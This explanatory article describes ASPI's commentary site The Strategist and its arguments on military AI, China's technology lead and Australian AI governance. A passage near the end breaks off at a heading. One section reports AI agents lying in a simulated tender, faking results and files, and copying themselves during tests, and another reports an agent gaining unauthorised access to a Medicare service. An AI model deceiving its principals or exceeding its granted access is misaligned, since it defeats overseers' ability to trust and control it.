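# The Strategist: the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site and its coverage of AI

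## What The Strategist is and how it publishes

The Strategist is the daily commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra owned by the Australian government. It has run since July 2012. It covers defence, national security and related subjects, and now publishes a good deal on artificial intelligence, including autonomous weapons, technology competition with China, and the rules governments should set for advanced models. The articles are short and signed, and most argue for a position. Readers include ministers' advisers and journalists, so the arguments may reach people who can act on them.

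### The institute behind the site

The government set up ASPI in 2001 to give ministers a source of defence advice besides their own departments. Its charter, as set out in ASPI's *2024–25 Annual Report* (2025), also commits it to encouraging public debate and developing experts in strategic policy. ASPI had 66 staff in June 2025, 50 of them in Canberra.

ASPI is a company limited by guarantee, a form common among non-profit bodies. Its members hold no shares but promise to pay a fixed sum towards its debts if it fails. It is also a Commonwealth company, so it is subject to both ordinary company law and the act that governs public bodies' use of money. ASPI explained this in October 2025 to Senate Estimates, the hearings where Australian senators question officials about spending. As far as the institute could tell, no Estimates committee had called it before.

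A council governs ASPI, and the Minister for Defence appoints its members. The Leader of the Opposition nominates one member, which is meant to keep the institute non-partisan. According to ASPI's *2025-26 Corporate Plan* (2025), the Prime Minister also nominates a member. These rules give the government of the day a large say in who oversees ASPI, though the charter requires the institute to work independently of government. The Varghese review, a 2024 review of Commonwealth funding for strategic policy work, recommended that the council get a bigger role in choosing its own members and that the Department of Defence send an observer.

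### From pitch to publication

ASPI spent its first decade publishing long reports. By late 2011 its senior analysts were planning something quicker. According to a short history on The Strategist, Andrew Davies, the first editor, complained that the evening news always cut a ten-minute television interview to its two most colourful sentences. With their own site, analysts could publish 800 words before the newspapers came out. Davies and his fellow editor, Natalie Sambhi, ran ten pieces of analysis on the day the government released its 2013 defence white paper.

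The 800-word length still applies. Outside authors now start by emailing a pitch of about five sentences, the first of which must contain the main contention, meaning the new opinion or assessment. The editors don't want a complete draft at that point, but they explain on The Strategist's *Submissions* page that they do want to know about commercial relationships and other possible conflicts of interest. If they like the pitch, the author's draft must include the signed statement "AI contributed no ideas to this article". Authors may still use AI for research or to improve their prose. It's hard to see how an editor could check where an idea came from, so the rule depends mostly on authors being honest.

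ASPI staff also write for the site, and some articles come through a partnership with Project Syndicate, which distributes opinion pieces to newspapers around the world. A small team chooses what to publish. ASPI's job advertisement *Junior subeditor for The Strategist* lists duties that include helping the editor select from "a large flow of submissions", commissioning pieces from staff and outsiders, and editing for accuracy and style.

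The Strategist's editors describe the writing they want in *The Stylish Strategist* (2026), a two-page guide for authors. Writing should be "journalistic, not academic". The main contention should be at the top, in plain words and short sentences, and the headline should be ten words at most. Links should be few, "maybe none", and the editors generally don't want links for verification unless many readers will doubt a statement.

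That last rule matters for anyone using the site as a source on AI. A claim without a link may well have solid evidence behind it, since house style tells authors to leave the link out. But readers can't tell whether a claim is well supported without finding the underlying report or official statement. Checking before publication is also lighter than for ASPI's research. Major reports go through internal and external peer review, whereas for The Strategist ASPI relies on what it calls "stringent editorial practices". The site's own history mentions careful editing and fact-checking, and states openly that The Strategist is not a peer-reviewed journal.

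On The Strategist's *About* page, the editors promise to correct any factual error promptly and append a notice to the article, and to flag other later changes, except trivial typos, with an editor's note. This is a good policy in principle, and it lets readers see whether an article has changed since publication. Readers who disagree with an argument but haven't found an error in it have a harder time responding. Under an older *Submissions Policy*, still online in September 2024, they could send in comments, which the editors vetted as they would an article. The current Submissions page doesn't invite comments, so critics presumably now have to pitch a reply like any other contributor.

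The Strategist distributes its articles to subscribers through a daily or weekly newsletter. Other non-commercial publishers may reprint them free under a Creative Commons licence, provided they change nothing, credit the author and link back. The licence doesn't cover Project Syndicate pieces.

ASPI republishes some articles in compendiums, which come out as reports in its series "Views from The Strategist". A recent one, *Strategy meets reality*, was published on 17 November 2026 and grew out of that year's ASPI Defence Conference. Its articles are about carrying out the government's 2026 National Defence Strategy, and one of its four parts covers how to split money between sophisticated platforms and newer technologies that could be ready sooner. APO, an online library of policy research, lists another compendium, on counterterrorism, simply as a "Report". Someone who finds it there could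 easily mistake it for a long research study, but it draws on short commentaries written under the rules above, and reprinting them doesn't add evidence.

### Whose opinion an article is

Every page of the site carries a footer disclaimer that opinions are the authors', not ASPI's. The institute applies the same principle to its research. ASPI told the Senate in a statement that judgments are those of individual analysts, made in their own names, and that the institute "does not have institutional views".

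This means that two Strategist articles can contradict each other without anyone at ASPI having changed position, and that an article's argument should strictly be attributed to its author, never to ASPI. It also lets the site publish people who would never agree on a common line. One page of The Strategist's *Authors* index, covering surnames that begin with T, lists the former Liberal prime minister Malcolm Turnbull, the left-wing senator Lidia Thorpe, the Indian politician Shashi Tharoor and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang. It also lists Takahiro Tsunamoto, whom Japan's defence ministry seconded to ASPI as a visiting fellow from 2024. The index shows range more than balance, though, because it includes people who have written only one article in fourteen years and doesn't separate them from regular contributors.

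The rule is less clear when staff write about ASPI's own work. On 2 December 2025 the site published *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (The Strategist, 2025), which introduced readers to *The party’s AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a new study of how China's AI systems affect human rights. The article carries its authors' names and the opinions are formally theirs, but it calls the study "ASPI's new report", and most readers will reasonably take the article as the institute's view. The disclaimer also doesn't cover how articles are selected. Each author may be free to argue anything, but editors decide which pitches to accept and which pieces to commission, so a site can develop a lean without having an institutional view.

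### How many people read it

In the year to June 2025, The Strategist published 995 articles by more than 300 authors, or roughly four every working day. ASPI put out 34 reports and other formal publications in the same period. The site drew 4.5 million page views. More than 6,000 people subscribed to the daily newsletter and more than 8,000 to the weekly one, though the two lists may overlap. Over 40% of readers were outside Australia, although the site mainly covers Australian defence policy. ASPI highlights readers in the United States, Britain, the Philippines and Singapore.

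A typical new article presumably gets between about 390 and 4,500 views. The upper figure is 4.5 million views divided by 995 articles. It is too high for a new article because the total covers the whole site, including an archive of more than 11,500 posts that people may still find through search engines or university reading lists. The lower figure is the same total spread evenly over the archive. It is probably too low, since people tend to read commentary on the news while it is still news. The annual totals can't narrow the range further.

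Views also vary widely between articles. In the site's early days, a popular piece might get 100 views. By about 2022, according to The Strategist, the most-read pieces were getting nearly 100,000, about as many as 22 articles at the 4,500 average. Most articles therefore probably get far fewer views than the average.

It is also unclear what ASPI counted. In its annual report, ASPI calls the 4.5 million "page views" in some places and "unique page views" in another. Page views usually count every time a page loads, while unique page views count each page once per visit, even if the visitor reloads it, and so give a lower total for the same traffic. ASPI more likely meant unique page views, since that is the label on its chart of the past five years. Neither measure counts people, because someone who reads ten articles adds ten views under both.

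Who reads a site like this may matter more than how many people do. According to ASPI's own history of the site, ministerial advisers regularly put posts into briefing notes, and journalists use the site to find analysts to interview. ASPI gives no numbers, but the account is plausible. If it's right, an article with a few hundred views could still have mattered.

### How AI got a program of its own

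ASPI worked on AI for years before giving the subject its own program. In December 2023 it began a joint project with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, on how AI would affect intelligence analysis (SCSP, 2023). ASPI's corporate plan of August 2025 still included no program for AI. Its AI work was mainly part of the Cyber, Technology and Security Program, which also runs the Critical Technology Tracker, a ranking of countries by research output. Most of the team that produced the December 2025 study of China's AI (Ryan and colleagues) worked in that program.

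The other venue for AI was the Sydney Dialogue, a conference on cyber and critical technologies that ASPI established in 2021 and that The Strategist previews and reports on. Its organisers want to bring together politicians, officials, companies and civil society, and to give India, Japan, Southeast Asia and Oceania more of a voice in a debate that the United States, China and Europe tend to dominate. On 14 September 2026 the Dialogue held a full-day event in Canberra on AI alone. The programme for ASPI's *TSD Artificial Intelligence Masterclass 2026* (2026) ranged from the race to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, to defence uses and AI safety. The listed speakers included the industry minister, Tim Ayres, the opposition frontbencher Andrew Hastie and the head of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity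 agency. Amazon Web Services sponsored the event, and one of its executives was also listed to speak.

By then ASPI had an AI and Security Program. Hollingworth (2026) reported its launch on 31 July 2026 in *ASPI launches AI and Security Program to tackle national security challenges*. The program covers international competition over AI, governance and technical standards, AI-enabled cyberattacks, the resilience of infrastructure and supply chains, and the use of AI in defence. Justin Bassi, ASPI's executive director, presented it as an expansion of work the Sydney Dialogue had begun. The program is to produce commentary as well as research, so The Strategist is an obvious outlet for that commentary.

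David Wroe leads the program and convenes the Dialogue. His background is in journalism and communications rather than computer science. According to an ASPI speaker biography, he was a reporter for nearly two decades, including many years covering national security for The Sydney Morning Herald and The Age, and then worked from 2019 to 2022 as media adviser and speechwriter to the foreign minister, Marise Payne. That experience fits a program built around policy advice and public argument, but technical work on AI models would need other people.

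By mid-November 2026 ASPI's website also listed a China and AI Policy Centre as a branch of the new program. China's AI industry was already a specialism at the institute. An ASPI analyst who writes the newsletter *AI Under Heaven—01* covers the industry, and previously covered it for two years at the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media.

Wroe's new job leaves open the question of who edits The Strategist. In April 2026 the site's About page still listed Wroe as ASPI's editorial director, which is a post at the institute and not the same as editor of the site. The site does have an editor, because the junior subeditor in the job advertisement reports to one, but the editor's name is not on the About page or the Submissions page. Earlier editors were publicly known; Larissa Joseph and Jack Norton held the job for years. The Interpreter, the rival site of the Lowy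 Institute in Sydney, names its managing editor, head of editorial and founding editor in its introduction for contributors. Outside authors send pitches for The Strategist to a shared address, and the person who decides on them is not publicly named.

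## What it argues about military AI and competition with China

Strategist authors mostly assume that the Australian Defence Force (ADF) will use AI. They disagree about which machines to buy, how soon those machines will work without a pilot, and when software should wait for a human decision. They disagree less about China, so readers have to test more of those arguments themselves.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

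The Strategist's *Artificial intelligence at war* (2024) raised the worry, repeated in later articles, that people stop thinking once a machine makes recommendations. Its main example is Lavender, an Israeli system that apparently identified 37,000 people linked to Hamas at the start of the Gaza war. Israeli forces had used it to gather long-term intelligence, but soon began using it to pick out individuals to attack. Foot soldiers were easier to find quickly than senior commanders, so they came to dominate the attack schedule. Analysts still had to approve each recommendation, but often took only 20 seconds.

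The author blames automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and action bias, the tendency to prefer acting to waiting. The author argues that these biases let a tool for choosing targets drive strategy. The article recommends designing the machine around the task people are doing with it and not switching it from one function to another. The author considers Ukraine's GIS Arta, an artillery system, the better model because it gives people a combined picture of the battlefield and leaves them to choose the target.

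It's unclear how much of the haste the software caused. Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from six unnamed intelligence officers, whose accounts the magazine +972 published in April 2024. The Israeli military replied that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of approved targets. The officers also described pressure from above to produce more targets, so a 20-second check may have resulted from orders as much as from bias. GIS Arta doesn't settle the question either, since firing artillery at an army in the field differs from tracking individuals in a city.

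The same article argues that in a war with China, both sides would use AI mainly to find enemy forces and to mislead the enemy's search for theirs. Ships and aircraft would be so easy to find that the first island chain, which runs from Indonesia past Taiwan and Okinawa to mainland Japan, could become a no man's land. The author thinks this favours defenders such as Australia, but might also tempt China to seize territory before others can respond.

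A few years earlier, *Contained, Enplaned and Restrained*, an Australian Army Journal article with sources up to March 2020, complained that Australian strategists hardly discussed any of this. It found that they worried mostly about geography, recommended more crewed aircraft and submarines, and treated AI as overstated or as a problem for later. Some of its examples came from The Strategist. In one, James Goldrick suggested that special forces might board an uncrewed ship and turn it against Australia.

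That finding rests on one author's reading of selected pieces, not a count of what commentators published. The author also cites a 2019 Strategist article on ethical AI for defence, so the site hadn't ignored the subject, which it clearly covers now. Some contributors still think the technology is oversold, but they base that view on evidence about drones.

### Cheap machines or capable ones

Davis (2025), in *The ADF isn't nearly fast enough*, wants Australia to start immediately on building cheap drones in large numbers and training with them at every level. The evidence is mostly a comparison with Ukraine, which has a much smaller economy but created an industry that produces thousands of drones a month. Meanwhile, Australia's defence accelerator ran a competition for small surveillance drones and didn't ask for strike drones.

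Davis writes that three firms signed $2.2 million contracts to provide 3,000 drones at $5,000 each. That many drones would cost $15 million, but the three contracts total $6.6 million, so either they covered only part of the order or a figure is wrong. Davis also calculates that the price of one Virginia-class nuclear submarine would buy more than 24,000 Sea Babies, the explosive uncrewed boats Ukraine uses against the Russian fleet. But a Sea Baby has a range of a little over 1,000 kilometres, enough to get from Darwin to Timor but not to most of the places where a nuclear submarine would be useful.

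Australia may also have to defend against cheap drones. According to The Strategist's *To beat cheap drones, Australia must make cheap interceptors* (2026), US forces have fired interceptors costing US$3.7 million at Iranian Shahed drones costing no more than US$50,000, a ratio of about 74 to 1. Ukraine's Sting, a small drone that a pilot flies into the attacker, costs US$2,100. The author wants Australia to make at least 10,000 similar interceptors for perhaps $100 million. That is well above the roughly $30 million that 10,000 Stings would cost in Ukraine at the article's exchange rate, so the estimate allows for Australian wages.

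Whether Australia needs that many depends on where an enemy could launch from. Peter Layton warns in *Australia, too, is in the shadow of the Shahed* (2026) that much of the country would be within range of an enemy on the islands to its north, though an enemy would have to establish itself there first. Australian forces deployed further north are the more immediate concern, since Shaheds launched from China could reach most of Southeast Asia. Another contributor to The Strategist argues that jamming should come first in the western Pacific, with cheap interceptors as the backup, because the bases and ports that need protecting are few and close together. Australia's northern bases are much more spread out than Taiwan's, so this argument only partly applies to Australia.

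The government has put much of its money into more sophisticated machines. The Strategist's *Sharks for filling the moat* (2025) argues for the Ghost Shark, an uncrewed submarine built by the American company Anduril. A five-year, $1.7 billion contract covers dozens of them, plus maintenance and further development. If "dozens" means at least 24, that is at most about $71 million each. The article predicts that Ghost Sharks will collect signals, listen for other submarines and lay mines, including in places too dangerous for a crew. Much of this is inference, because the government and Anduril have disclosed few specifications.

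They acknowledge the design's limits. A Ghost Shark probably cruises at 6 or 7 km/h to save its battery, so covering its minimum stated range of 3,200 kilometres would take about three weeks. It is too slow to manoeuvre for a torpedo attack. They suggest carrying it partway by ship, or sending it out before a war to wait on the seabed. Both would help, but they require Australia to foresee the war.

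The Ghost Bat, a fighter-like drone that Boeing developed in Australia to fly alongside piloted jets, shot down a jet-powered target with a missile in a trial in late 2025. The Strategist's *Air-to-air shot a momentous step forward for the Ghost Bat* reported $1.4 billion of new funding to buy six more. That money also pays for developing a prototype of the next version, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Funding boost for Australian-made Ghost Bat* (2025), so each aircraft costs less than the $233 million that dividing the total by six would give.

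Before the test, The Strategist's *Future RAAF air combat capability (1)* had argued that the Ghost Bat wouldn't fulfil its potential without long-range weapons. It also called for long endurance, high performance and ideally air-to-air refuelling, and accepted that this would cost more. Each improvement makes the aircraft harder to buy in numbers and each loss more serious. An assessment quoted in RUSI's *From ‘Top Gun’ to Ghost Bats* (2026) went further, finding that most configurations gave a less effective force than putting the same money and people into extra weapons and decoys for the piloted jets. A successful missile shot doesn't answer that objection, which is about what else the money could buy.

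ASPI analyst Malcolm Davis takes a position between the two camps. ASPI's *Aligning for advantage* (2025) recommends that all three services get a mix of expensive and cheap autonomous systems, instead of concentrating on small numbers of Ghost Bats and Ghost Sharks. This seems the most defensible position, because much of the disagreement depends on how far the machines must travel. The accelerator's drones were to fly 5 kilometres, which is enough for an infantry unit. A machine that has to cross the seas north of Australia needs far more fuel or battery, and can't be nearly as cheap.

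### How soon, and who decides

The Strategist's *ADF must master the fight tonight before betting on tomorrow’s autonomy* (2026) argues that Australia should train many more pilots for cheap drones, most of which still need them, before it spends heavily on drones that fly and attack by themselves. The author traced citations between research papers to judge how mature each technology was. Research behind piloted racing drones peaked between 2011 and 2015, roughly a decade before armies used such drones widely in Ukraine. Research on autonomous racing did not break through until 2023, and the papers on cheap guidance systems form a much thinner citation network. The author concludes that reliable autonomy on even a simple battlefield will be ready for wide use in 2026 to 2028 at the earliest. The scientist who led the 2023 work thinks that level of autonomy is more likely decades away.

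Citation maps are a weak guide to this. Engineers adapting drones in a war don't usually publish papers, so a lack of papers may reflect secrecy as much as immature technology. The forecast also extrapolates from a single earlier technology, and the period it covers had already begun when the article appeared. The advice to train pilots is more convincing than the forecast, since pilots are useful now whichever date is right. The author also wants Australia to build simulations and training data for later autonomous systems.

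Jamming is the main reason not to rely on drone pilots for long. If the enemy cuts the radio link, a piloted drone is useless, but one that recognises its own target can carry on. Proposals to keep a person in charge of every attack face the same problem. In Sian Powell's *Australia invests billions in AI ‘killer drones’ while resisting global ban*, Deane-Peter Baker, an ethicist at the University of New South Wales, points out that a "human in the loop" needs a reliable link to the weapon. A submerged Ghost Shark, for example, will often lack one.

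Aina Turillazzi worries more about AI's effect on commanders than about individual weapons. The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026) draws on her longer policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces*. Australia plans to invest about $425 billion in defence capability by 2035–36, and much of that investment involves AI. Systems that shorten the time between detection and response are valuable in routine operations, but in a crisis over Taiwan, fast alerts could push leaders to decide before they have a full intelligence picture.

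Turillazzi also sees a risk in how China might interpret these systems. Ghost Sharks and undersea sensors help Australia monitor waters important to nuclear-armed submarines. A Chinese commander couldn't easily tell whether Australia was looking for ordinary warships or for the submarines China relies on to retaliate after a nuclear attack. China might escalate because it feared losing those submarines. Turillazzi proposes points at which software must wait for human review, records that let auditors examine important AI-assisted decisions, and a public statement of which decisions Australia won't automate.

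The argument about speed is plausible, but Turillazzi supports it with scenarios and cites no case in which AI alerts caused an escalation. Turillazzi also wrongly cites Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions as requiring informed human judgment in targeting. Article 36 requires states to review whether new weapons are lawful. The duties of people who plan and decide on attacks are in Article 57, which Turillazzi could cite to make the same point.

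Other contributors think Australia's rules are already too tight. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), issued in March, covers AI for both combat and support work, from research to decommissioning. Two months later, The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* (2026) warned that the policy threatened AI-enabled electronic warfare systems, which find and disrupt enemy signals. The author points to a 2025 exercise in Estonia, where about ten drone operators put two NATO battalions out of action in half a day. The exercise is good evidence that NATO forces lacked defences against drones, but it doesn't show that an AI policy was the reason.

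The two complaints are easier to reconcile than they seem. Software that retunes a jammer has to act within moments, and a mistake may do little harm. A decision to raise a fleet's readiness can usually wait a few minutes while a person checks the evidence. Applying the same rules to both would either slow the jammer too much or let the fleet's readiness be raised without enough checking.

### What the Critical Technology Tracker counts

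ASPI's best-known figures on technology competition with China come from its Critical Technology Tracker. To build the tracker, ASPI's researchers write a search query for each technology and run it on Web of Science, a large database of academic papers. For the first edition, in March 2023, they collected about 2.2 million papers published from 2018 to 2022, across 44 technologies.

They then keep the most-cited 10% of each year's papers on a technology, which is what "highly cited" means here. Going year by year keeps older papers from having an advantage just because they have had longer to collect citations. They divide the credit for each paper equally among its authors, then split each author's share among that author's affiliations. A paper by one researcher in Beijing and another in Sydney therefore counts as half a paper for China and half for Australia. Adding up these fractions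 gives each country's share, and the country with the largest share ranks first.

The 2023 edition of the Tracker ranked China first in 37 of 44 technologies. In machine learning, it credited China with about 33% of highly cited research and the United States with about 18%. The United States ranked first in natural language processing, the field behind chatbots. The Tracker has since grown to 74 technologies, including ten added in the expansion that The Strategist announced, and China led in 66 of them by December 2025.

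A lead of this kind is some evidence of the strength of a country's universities and research institutes, but much weaker evidence of what the country can use. Companies keep many of their most valuable AI methods secret, armies don't publish their best work, and the Tracker can't count unpublished papers. A country also needs chips, engineers, factories and customers to turn research into working systems. A commentary from Harvard Kennedy School similarly argues that a lead in language models doesn't automatically become a lead in using AI in the physical world, which takes local government support, investors and manufacturers willing to put robots on the factory floor. The author thinks China's system is good at this, so the gap between research and deployment doesn't always favour the United States.

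Researchers may cite colleagues in their own country more readily, which would inflate the citation counts of a country with a very large research workforce. According to The Strategist, critical technology research is already dividing into a Chinese system and one centred on the United States and its allies. If the two sides read each other's work less, their citation counts will become harder to compare.

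ASPI responds that the Tracker is a leading indicator, providing evidence of research performance, strategic intent and possible future capability. ASPI doesn't claim that it measures what countries can deploy today. That defence is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how long a research lead takes to have practical effects. The April 2026 drone article used similar evidence and found a lag of three to four years for commercial use and about ten for military use. Other technologies could take longer or never reach use.

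### Repression as a safety problem

The December 2025 article on AI safety begins by objecting to how Silicon Valley companies define the term. They use "AI safety" for systems that reflect human values and protect people's well-being, so a chatbot that encourages self-harm counts as unsafe. The article argues that this definition leaves out governments that use AI against their own citizens. Its main evidence is ASPI's own study, *The party's AI*. The text is also on Open Forum as *‘AI safety’ also means protection from authoritarian abuse*.

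Ryan and colleagues gave Chinese AI models politically sensitive images and examined what the models refused to discuss or left out. They found that censorship reached images as well as text. They also described the use of AI at successive stages of China's criminal justice system, from surveillance and policing to the courts and prison, and efforts to build language models for minority languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan, which could help the authorities monitor what people say. They found that Chinese technology companies sell online censorship tools to other businesses, which gives the sellers a commercial reason to improve them. They also looked at Chinese companies' use of AI abroad, focusing on fishing, where it helps Chinese fleets find fish that local fishers depend on.

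The image tests are the strongest part, because other researchers can repeat them with the same models. Evidence about police and courts is harder to assess from outside. Official documents and company announcements can show what an agency bought or planned, but they are less useful for judging how well a system works or how often officers use it. Vendors have an incentive to exaggerate, but even a poor system can do serious harm if a court trusts it.

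The new definition is open to doubt even if all of these findings are correct. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice has usually failed to do what its developer wanted, whereas a censorship model that blocks a picture of a protest is doing what its operator wants, and better engineering may make it more effective. Treating both as "AI safety" problems draws attention to repression, but it may also obscure the fact that they need different remedies. Export controls or human rights law might help against censorship, but they would do little about dangerous chatbot advice.

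### Chinese agents that cheat

In early October 2026 The Strategist ran an article on Chinese AI agents, programs that use AI models to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Its author argues that they are as prone to cheating as American ones, and that the big difference is how outsiders would find out if one caused a cybersecurity incident.

The first claim has decent support. About a week earlier, Reuters had published an investigation, which AsiaOne reprinted as *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026). According to Stan's *Chinese-powered AI agents show the same deception as their US rivals* (2026), the investigation drew on 200 documents, and some of the agents they described had copied themselves during tests. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI agents also able to lie and scheme* (2026) summarised two cases. Agents running on models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot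 lied about their abilities in order to win a simulated business tender, and kept up the deception when told to try again. Others hid a failure by simulating results and fabricating files. These cases show that Chinese models can behave this way, but not how often they do so in ordinary use or whether they do so as often as American models.

The claim about disclosure is harder to test because the incidents that matter most are the ones nobody has reported, but one case offers some indirect evidence for it. In November 2025, ASPI analysts discussed in The Strategist how Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used tools from the American AI company Anthropic. The case became public because Anthropic disclosed it. If the hackers had run a model on their own computers, no company would have been in a position to notice.

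Later in October 2026, after the article on cheating agents came out, The Straits Times' *Rogue Chinese AI really wants to go to the zoo* (2026) reported that international researchers had found agents on a Tencent cloud platform going rogue while trying to learn which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use. The discovery came from outside researchers, which fits the earlier article's argument that news from China takes a different route. But it also shows that outsiders can sometimes detect such behaviour without waiting for a Chinese company or ministry to announce it.

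Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, notes that Chinese researchers and policymakers have acknowledged the risks of AI in general, and that Beijing has published a safety framework warning that AI development may accelerate itself. Thorbecke wants direct channels through which American and Chinese companies and researchers could share safety information. ChinaTalk's *china on the hugging face incident* describes models that people can run on their own machines as valuable for safety work because they are relatively transparent and controllable. Anyone can download an open Chinese model and test whether it lies, but such tests won't reveal what an agent has already done inside a company's private network.

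## What it proposes on AI governance, and what policymakers did

Many of The Strategist's proposals for governing AI come from outside ASPI, and several of the main ones come from one charity, Good Ancestors Policy. The charity recommends ways to reduce Australia's biggest risks, and has used the site to argue for a safety institute, new regulation and a crisis plan. The government has since taken several steps similar to those the charity proposed, but there is little evidence that it did so because of the articles.

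### The case for a safety institute

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and advises on their risks. Greg Sadler argued for an Australian one in The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025). Open Forum's repost, *Time for an Australian AI safety institute?*, identifies Sadler as chief executive of Good Ancestors. Sadler worried that because the United States was deregulating its AI companies and racing China, the companies were less likely to deal with dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks at the source. Sadler therefore argued that Australia needed its own experts to examine the models.

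Sadler also saw merit in an Australian AI Act that would set basic requirements for high-risk models, but expected opposition from Washington. An American industry association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta had just complained to the Trump administration about Australia's proposed rules. An institute could start work without provoking that opposition, and would give Australia a say in international talks. This approach is tactically sensible, but an institute without legal powers can test only models that anyone can download and whatever else companies choose to share.

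The article's opening claim is weaker. Sadler writes that Australia was the only signatory that hadn't met its commitments under the Seoul Declaration, agreed at an AI summit in May 2024, and takes those commitments to include creating an institute. But in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the ten countries and the European Union "support" efforts to create safety institutes, research programmes "and/or other relevant institutions". A government could meet that commitment without creating a new institute. The UTS Human Technology Institute (2025), a university research centre in Sydney, refers instead to Australia's 2024 commitment to join an international network of safety institutes, which is a better basis for Sadler's point.

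### Risks without a regulator

In September 2025 Sadler and Luke Freeman argued in The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* that existing regulators can handle AI in their own fields, such as medical devices or aviation, but that nobody is responsible for the risks of general-purpose models. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, had called for a pause on mandatory rules until someone had looked for gaps of this kind. The article was based on a Good Ancestors report that Freeman co-wrote, which the charity had promoted in a press release, *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps*.

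Good Ancestors asked 64 experts about five threats:

- agents that are unreliable at their tasks
- agents that exceed their authority
- open models that someone has modified to be dangerous
- easier access to dangerous capabilities, such as making biological weapons
- companies losing control of a model

The experts estimated the chance that each threat would cause at least "moderate" harm (more than nine deaths or more than $20 million in costs) in Australia within five years. They ranked access to dangerous capabilities first, at 40–50%. If it happened, they expected 201 to 1,000 deaths or $2 billion to $20 billion in damage a year. They gave loss of control a 10–20% chance. For each threat, at least 78% of the experts considered the government's current measures inadequate.

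Twenty million dollars is a low threshold for a national threat, and one serious cyberattack could pass it, so the 40–50% figure isn't the chance of a biological attack. Sadler and Freeman also compare the survey answers with Britain's official risk assessment, and rank all five threats above terrorist attacks on public transport. Some of that difference may come from who answered, because people who work on AI may worry about it more than others do. There is also no long record of past cases to check their answers against.

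Sadler and Freeman recommend diplomacy to slow the race between the United States and China, a safety institute, wider coverage of AI under critical infrastructure law, and legal duties for developers. Soon afterwards, in June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact on systems minor. The breach supports the warning that agents would exceed their authority, but not the estimates of how much harm agents would do.

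By then Good Ancestors had also proposed a plan for AI emergencies. *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, by Emily Grundy, a policy officer at the charity, and Sadler, reprints an article that The Strategist first published in February as *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026). Australia's crisis framework lists hazards and puts particular ministers and departments in charge of them. The closest hazard to an AI incident is a cyber incident, which the framework defines as harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon causes none of these harms, so the government might call in the wrong people and follow the wrong plan.

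Grundy and Sadler want the framework to list AI incidents separately. They also want officials to settle in advance who can restrict access to a model, roll back a service or ask a computing provider to act. A year earlier, China had listed AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks in its national emergency plan.

The Medicare breach gives Grundy and Sadler's argument mixed support. Unauthorised access to a government system fits the existing cyber category well enough. The bigger problem was that OpenAI didn't tell the government until months later, and no response plan can start until someone knows about the incident. Closer contact with AI companies, which they recommend, might have helped, but a legal duty to report would probably help more.

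### Data centres as a bargaining chip

In The Strategist's *Stability, alliances and renewables* (June 2025), Sadler and a co-author also argue that Australia should host computing for its allies rather than try to compete in frontier models. Training a frontier model already cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and they thought it might soon cost hundreds of billions. They saw Australia as suited to hosting because it has renewable energy, stable politics and strong alliances. Hosting would bring in money and "at least some strategic leverage" over safety rules, because Australia could set conditions for using its data centres.

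Others draw the opposite lesson from Australia's dependence on foreign technology. Two months earlier, The Strategist's *As China's AI industry grows, Australia must support its own* (2025) had called for a domestic AI industry. Hendry (2026) reports in *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra* that local technology companies made a similar case to a Senate committee in October 2026. They didn't want the government to rely only on American companies training models in Australia.

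The government published its expectations for new data centres on 23 March 2026, covering matters such as security, jobs, electricity and water. Two days later, The Strategist's *Capturing the data centre gold rush is a strategic imperative for Australia* (2026) welcomed them but pointed out that they set no targets and that the states handle much of the approval process. On 30 March, The Strategist's *Data centres are Australia's chance to shape AI's future* (2026) argued that AI companies with a substantial presence in Australia would pay more attention to its policies and work more closely with its safety institute and defence agencies.

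The March article also proposes that Australia relax copyright law so that companies can train models there. The author thinks companies are less concerned about the price of a licence than about the precedent. A company that paid for Australian training data would concede that a market for it exists, which could weaken its defence in American courts. The author suggests that companies pay into a fund for creative workers instead.

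The article supports this with the remark that "Australia needs AI companies more than AI companies need Australia". That may be a good reason to change the law, but it is a poor basis for leverage. The article also puts American technology companies' spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 at $940 billion. Elsewhere, The Strategist reported that Microsoft would invest $25 billion in Australia by the end of 2029 and Amazon's cloud business $20 billion from 2025 to 2029. These multi-year investments together equal about 5% of the American companies' spending in 2026 alone.

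Washington also has powers that data centres wouldn't remove. In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreigners' use of Anthropic's newest models. The Strategist's *As Trump restricts frontier AI, Australia needs options* recommended hosting data centres so that the Americans would need Australia as much as Australia needs them. But an American company has to obey American export controls wherever its computers are. Merchant (2026), in *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a report for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, calls Australia's position one of structural dependence. Hosting probably gives Australia real influence over how companies use its power and water, and perhaps over local researchers' access to computing. It gives Australia much less influence over what Washington lets those companies export.

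### Should the state control AI companies?

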